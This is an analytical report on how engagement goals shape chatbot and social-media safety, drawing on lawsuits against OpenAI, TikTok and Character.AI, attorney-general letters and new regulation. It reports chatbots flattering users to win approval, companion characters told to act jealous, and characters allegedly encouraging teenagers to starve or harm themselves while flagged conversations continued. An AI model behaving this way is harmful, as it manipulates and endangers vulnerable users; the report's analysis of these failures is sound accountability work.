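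The predictor's errors also leave some teenagers out of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched after criticism and legal complaints, according to CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026). Even the teenagers it covers get only some protection. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, based on Common Sense Media's tests, found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play, but that other protections failed and some became worse with the new teen mode. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18.

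Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, objects to having separate rules for teens and adults. He argues that OpenAI has shown it can switch off harmful features and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. His argument is persuasive for some rules, such as the one that bars the teen version from suggesting it has personal feelings for the user. A lonely 40-year-old could benefit from that rule as much as a 15-year-old. The argument is less persuasive for limits on violent or sexual content, because many adults have good reasons to want such content. OpenAI could let adults opt in to the teen rules.

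### The numbers staff try to raise

Staff goals affect a product long before any launch meeting, because they influence which ideas people propose. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Musk repeatedly championed a new metric in meetings at xAI, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking with Grok. Grok's companion character Ani had instructions to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another companion had instructions to add a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled. The report doesn't establish that staff wrote these instructions to raise the metric, but they seem very well suited to doing so.

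*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Nick Turley's Code Orange memo, two months later, was therefore consistent with the post when it set a target for daily users. But return visits were one of the measures on which HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, had done well, so dropping time spent as a goal would not have stopped HH.

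OpenAI repeated its pledge about time spent in January 2026, when it announced advertising in ChatGPT. Communicate's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust* reports that the company says it puts user trust first, followed by user value, advertiser value and revenue. OpenAI also says ads don't influence the chatbot's answers. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2026) expected the company to keep its other advertising promises in the short term but thought the one about time spent would be harder to keep. That seems right, because people who use ChatGPT more can see more ads, which gives OpenAI a financial reason to want longer use even if no team has it as a goal.

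Anthropic's post on user wellbeing describes safeguards such as the helpline banner. The company's launch of Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology filter is better evidence of its priorities, because it shows that Anthropic will accept complaints to reduce the risk of a biological weapon. The launch doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a model that users loved because it agreed with them too much, a harm that is less dramatic and more tempting to overlook.

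There is therefore little evidence that such statements constrain decisions. OpenAI gave up some approval when it made GPT-5 less flattering, and it shelved adult mode, which would presumably have attracted users. But lawsuits, advisers and investors were also pushing it in that direction, so neither decision shows that a published principle made the difference. Clearer evidence would be a company turning down a profitable change that no outsider had objected to, and citing its principle as the reason. A few such cases may exist unnoticed, since companies seldom publicize products they decided not to build.

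### The case for engagement measures

OpenAI defends its interest in return visits by saying they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Return visits are better evidence of usefulness than time spent, because a chatbot can lengthen a conversation by being slow to get to the point, while someone who comes back a week later has had a chance to find out whether the advice worked. Tracking return visits also helps protect a company against the cruder tactics of companion apps, but much less against flattery, which people enjoy and come back for.

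A company can also argue that a product protects only the people who use it, so a safer version may raise total harm if it drives users to a more dangerous competitor. In the example of the chatbot with 100 million users and 10,000 serious harms a week, suppose a safer version cuts the harm rate by 20%, but a tenth of the users leave for a rival. The 90 million who stay would suffer 7,200 harms a week. Total harm would rise only if the 10 million who left suffered more than 2,800, which means the rival would have to be more than 2.8 times as dangerous per user as the original version.

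Some rivals may be that dangerous, as Grok's image editing suggests. But the argument depends on where people go when they leave, so a company that relies on it should find out. Some will stop using chatbots or ask a friend instead. The more people do this, the higher the rival's harm rate would have to be for the argument to work.

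## What have lawsuits brought to light, and what do regulators now ask for?

Companies rarely publish what their safety systems miss or what happens after a system flags something. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from lawsuits, where the evidence varies in strength. A complaint contains one side's allegations. It may quote internal documents, which are better evidence, although the plaintiff chooses the quotations. Witnesses testify under oath and face questions from the other side. Only a judge or jury can make a finding, and companies often settle before that happens.

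### What TikTok's staff wrote about its moderation figures

In October 2024, Kentucky sued TikTok over harm to children, and a dozen other states and the District of Columbia brought their own cases. Kentucky's complaint quoted internal documents from an investigation that had lasted more than two years. The state blacked out these passages, but the attorney general's office accidentally revealed them. Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* describes the full text, which a judge then sealed.

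In one internal communication, TikTok called its published moderation metrics "largely misleading" because, although it was good at moderating the content it caught, the metrics didn't account for the content it missed. Kentucky alleges that TikTok knew how much it missed and kept this from the public. The state says that about 36% of content that normalized pedophilia stayed up, as did half of the content that glorified the sexual assault of minors.

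The complaint also describes how TikTok judged its 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, which users could easily switch off. In an experiment, the limit's prompts cut average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107 (about 1.4%). Kentucky alleges that less screen time was not among TikTok's three measures of success, the first of which was better public trust through media coverage. TikTok allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, and an executive approved the limit only if it had little effect on the company's "core metrics". If so, TikTok restricted how much its own safety feature could reduce engagement, much as Facebook did when it refused safety changes that would reduce "meaningful social interactions".

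A TikTok spokesman said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. He pointed to safeguards such as default screen-time limits and the removal of suspected underage users. The full documents might make the executive's condition look more reasonable. More context seems less likely to justify the moderation figures, because they cover only the content the company caught and don't measure how much it missed.

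### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages as self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, according to Tech Policy Press. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The parents' central claim, according to PPC Land, is that no safety protocol ended the conversations or directed him to human help. Fortune (2025) reports a less absolute allegation, that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't.

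The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC for the family, alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules to keep users engaged. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told it to give users who raised the subject "a space" to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

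OpenAI's guidelines are public, so their wording is easy to check, but the motive behind them is hard to establish. A rule against quitting the conversation makes conversations longer, but a counselor might also defend it, because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling more alone. Internal messages about how refusals affected usage would be much better evidence of the motive than the rule itself.

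The family also points out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. The increase followed the February change, but Adam might have written more under either rule if his condition was getting worse.

OpenAI declined to discuss the details of the amended complaint and said that it continually improves its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company denied causing Adam's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

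Both sides' figures could be correct, because a chatbot can refer a user to a helpline 100 times and still continue the conversation that prompted each referral. The case therefore depends more on how OpenAI should have responded to what the classifier detected than on whether the classifier worked.

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the parents want ChatGPT to have age verification, parental controls, and a rule that automatically ends a conversation when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm. People who are grieving or mention a past depression seldom need to discuss methods, so the last rule would wrongly interrupt far fewer of them than a rule about any mention of suicide.

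### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create AI characters and talk to them. In January 2026, Kentucky sued the company and its two founders. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. Kentucky alleges that the company designed its characters to attract children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing".

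The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls the company's filters "ineffectual and reactive rather than preventive". In one example, a journalist used an account with a stated age of 16 to talk to a character that promoted anorexia. A warning appeared only after the character had given harmful advice, and the conversation continued much as before. Researchers for the television program *60 Minutes* similarly clicked past a suicide-help message and kept chatting.

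The first public version of Kentucky's complaint had most of the state's examples redacted. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the unredacted version, which the state filed in October. One chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and told them to starve themselves. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. In March 2025, a user told the company's help center that a character had mocked their mental illness and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. Kentucky says the help center sent an automated reply promising to look into it.

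The examples don't show how often such replies occurred, and Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, couldn't reproduce the behavior. But he tried in October 2026, after the company had added safeguards, so his test is weak evidence of how the product behaved in 2025.

Most of the evidence about motive concerns haste. Kentucky quotes co-founder Noam Shazeer telling an interviewer that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". That suggests the company was willing to release a product before it understood the risks. It doesn't establish that anyone chose a more engaging version over a safer one, which is what the GPT-4o and Facebook accounts describe.

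Character.AI told The Record that users' safety was its highest priority and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chats for Americans under 18 (*Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*). Kentucky says in its complaint that children can get around the restriction by entering a false birthdate.

The best-known claim against Character.AI is that one of its characters encouraged 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III to kill himself. No court has ruled on that claim. The company and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled with his mother in January 2026. In October, Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy, citing high costs and possible legal liabilities.

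### What juries have found

Cases against social media companies have already reached jury verdicts. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about children's safety on its platforms, and ordered it to pay $375 million. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users. It awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child.

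These are findings, not allegations, though companies can appeal them. They concern deception, design and warnings, and neither specifies which ranking weight or training reward a company may use. A platform could respond by changing its ranking, or by adding warnings and describing its safety more cautiously.

Lawyers now use the same approach against chatbots. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted more than 20 pending cases against OpenAI in June, including one from Florida that seeks to hold Altman personally liable. It also reports that courts have rejected defenses based on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kentucky argues that a chatbot's words aren't a user's post, because the company controls the model's training, including its "reinforcement-learning protocols". If that argument succeeds,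 a reward for user approval could count as a design defect.

### How the conflict stays out of published figures

TikTok's documents describe a simple way to hide a problem, which is to measure only what the classifier catches. Suppose users upload 1,000 videos that break a rule. The classifier finds and removes 500, 490 of them before anyone watches. The company can truthfully report that 98% of the videos it removed had no views, although half of the harmful videos are still up. If a better classifier found and removed 700, 600 of them before anyone watched, the published figure would fall to 86%, even though users were safer.

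Meta's prevalence measure avoids this error, because reviewers label a sample of all views, including views of posts that the classifier missed. But it is an average, so it can hide harm to a small group. Kentucky's complaint cites press reports that Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent more than 2 billion minutes a month with its characters. That is only about 3 minutes per user per day. The average would be the same whether everyone used the product lightly or 2% of users spent two hours a day and everyone else averaged about one minute. In the second case, the 2% would account for 72% of all the time.

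An average over views can also make a common experience look rare. Early in 2025, bullying and harassment made up about 0.07% of views on Facebook. If these posts were spread evenly, someone who saw 1,000 posts a week would have about an even chance of seeing at least one of them in a given week. Surveys come closer to what people experience. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, testified to the US Senate in 2023 about an internal Instagram survey in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week.

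Breaking the figures down by age helps only if the company knows users' ages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the company's records showed 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, 2.1 million of them with a stated age under 18. The states think the company misclassified many more minors as adults. Any harm to those children would be heavily diluted in the figures for adults.

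The Raine case suggests another gap, between flagging a message and acting on it. A company could truthfully report that its classifier recognizes 95% of messages about self-harm even if it never acted on a flag. A more useful figure would be the share of high-confidence flags that changed the chatbot's reply or reached a human reviewer, and how long that took.

A 90% confidence threshold would have triggered action on 23 of Adam's flagged messages, and a 50% threshold on 181. A system that scores each message separately also treats the hundredth flag on an account like the first. Counting flags per user would correct this, but a novelist writing about suicide could accumulate just as many. Repeated flags are therefore a better reason for human review of the conversation than for an automatic block. Such review takes staff, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest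 Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that "cannot keep up" with the disturbing messages.

### Two letters from state attorneys general

On August 25, 2025, the attorneys general of 44 US states and territories wrote to the main chatbot companies, shortly after Reuters revealed Meta's rules on romantic chats with children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They complained that social media companies had treated broken lives as "an irrelevant blip on engagement metrics." They told the chatbot companies to "err on the side of child safety, always" and promised to hold them accountable, but didn't say how a company should train, test or measure its product.

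A second letter that December was much more specific. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025) lists 13 recipients, including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Chai and Character.AI's maker, and gives January 16, 2026 as the coalition's deadline for commitments. The coalition asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. It also wanted outside researchers to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval, Storyboard18 reports.

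The attorneys general asked companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", as quoted by Gizmodo and others. Georgetown Law (2025) had proposed this in the same words a month earlier. It also said companies should tie staff performance measures to safety as well as growth, and publish who approved each release.

The attorneys general asked companies to keep revenue out of safety decisions, but it isn't clear what that would change. OpenAI's training on thumbs-ups optimized approval, not revenue. A company could make its safety team completely independent of its finance team and still reward a model for pleasing users. The letter's definition of sycophancy comes closer to the cause. According to Fox Rothschild (2025), it covers a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", including by exploiting the people who evaluate it. But the attorneys general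 did not ask companies to stop rewarding models for approval.

They also write, in the copy of their letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, that such outputs have harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities". If that is right, a company can't solve the problem just by identifying and protecting users in distress.

MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech* describes another demand, that companies notify users "promptly, clearly, and directly" if they may have received harmful flattery or encouragement of delusions. This could help people who never noticed the problem, and it might improve the company's data if they then changed their ratings. But a company can notify users only about replies its classifier detects. If it sets the classifier's threshold low, it would also tell many people that good advice had been harmful.

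Such letters have no legal force. Gizmodo suggests that they mainly create a record of warnings that could help the states in later lawsuits. Kentucky, which signed both letters, sued Character.AI a month after the second. By May 2026, some companies had begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

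### Rules that require warnings and reports

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a published protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

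None of this restricts what a company rewards in training. An early draft of the bill came close to doing so by requiring companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This figure may reveal little, as the Raine case shows. If OpenAI's account is correct, Adam's conversations alone would have added more than 100 referrals to the total. A rising number could mean that a company had gotten better at recognizing distress, that more users were in distress, or that its chatbot repeated a phone number without changing anything else. To tell these apart, a regulator would also need to know what happened after each referral.

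The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has so far mostly demanded information. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The order required them to answer these questions but not to change their products.

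The FTC's 2026 investigation could have greater consequences, because the agency is using its authority over unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, Anthropic has said the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models, though a demand for documents doesn't itself require such changes.

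### Rules that could reach training

The European Union has gone furthest toward regulating the engagement signal itself, though for feeds rather than chatbots. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and then reduce the risks their services create, including risks to children and people's well-being. The act lists changes to recommendation algorithms among the possible measures.

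In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommendation system, and said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night. The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change its recommendation system and add effective screen-time breaks. TikTok rejected the finding. If the Commission confirms a violation in a final decision, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

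The demand to adapt a recommendation system could require changing the weights that determine which posts rank highest, whereas a warning leaves those weights unchanged. But the duty to assess and reduce risks applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A small companion app could train on conversation length without falling under this duty, however attached its users became.

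In October 2026, forty attorneys general filed a notice in the US bankruptcy case of Character.AI's maker. They want any buyer to stop using chats to train models beyond what users and parents validly agreed to, and they want users to be able to delete their data before a sale. Kentucky had already alleged that the company used children's conversations to improve its model without telling anyone. The limit on training would deprive a developer of some engagement data, but a model could still learn to maximize engagement from the conversations of adults who consented.

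The states also want to make the company's safety measures binding. The Illinois Attorney General warns in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that the current restrictions on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. By late November, attorneys general were trying to stop an auction of users' chat histories, which officials warned would include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories*).
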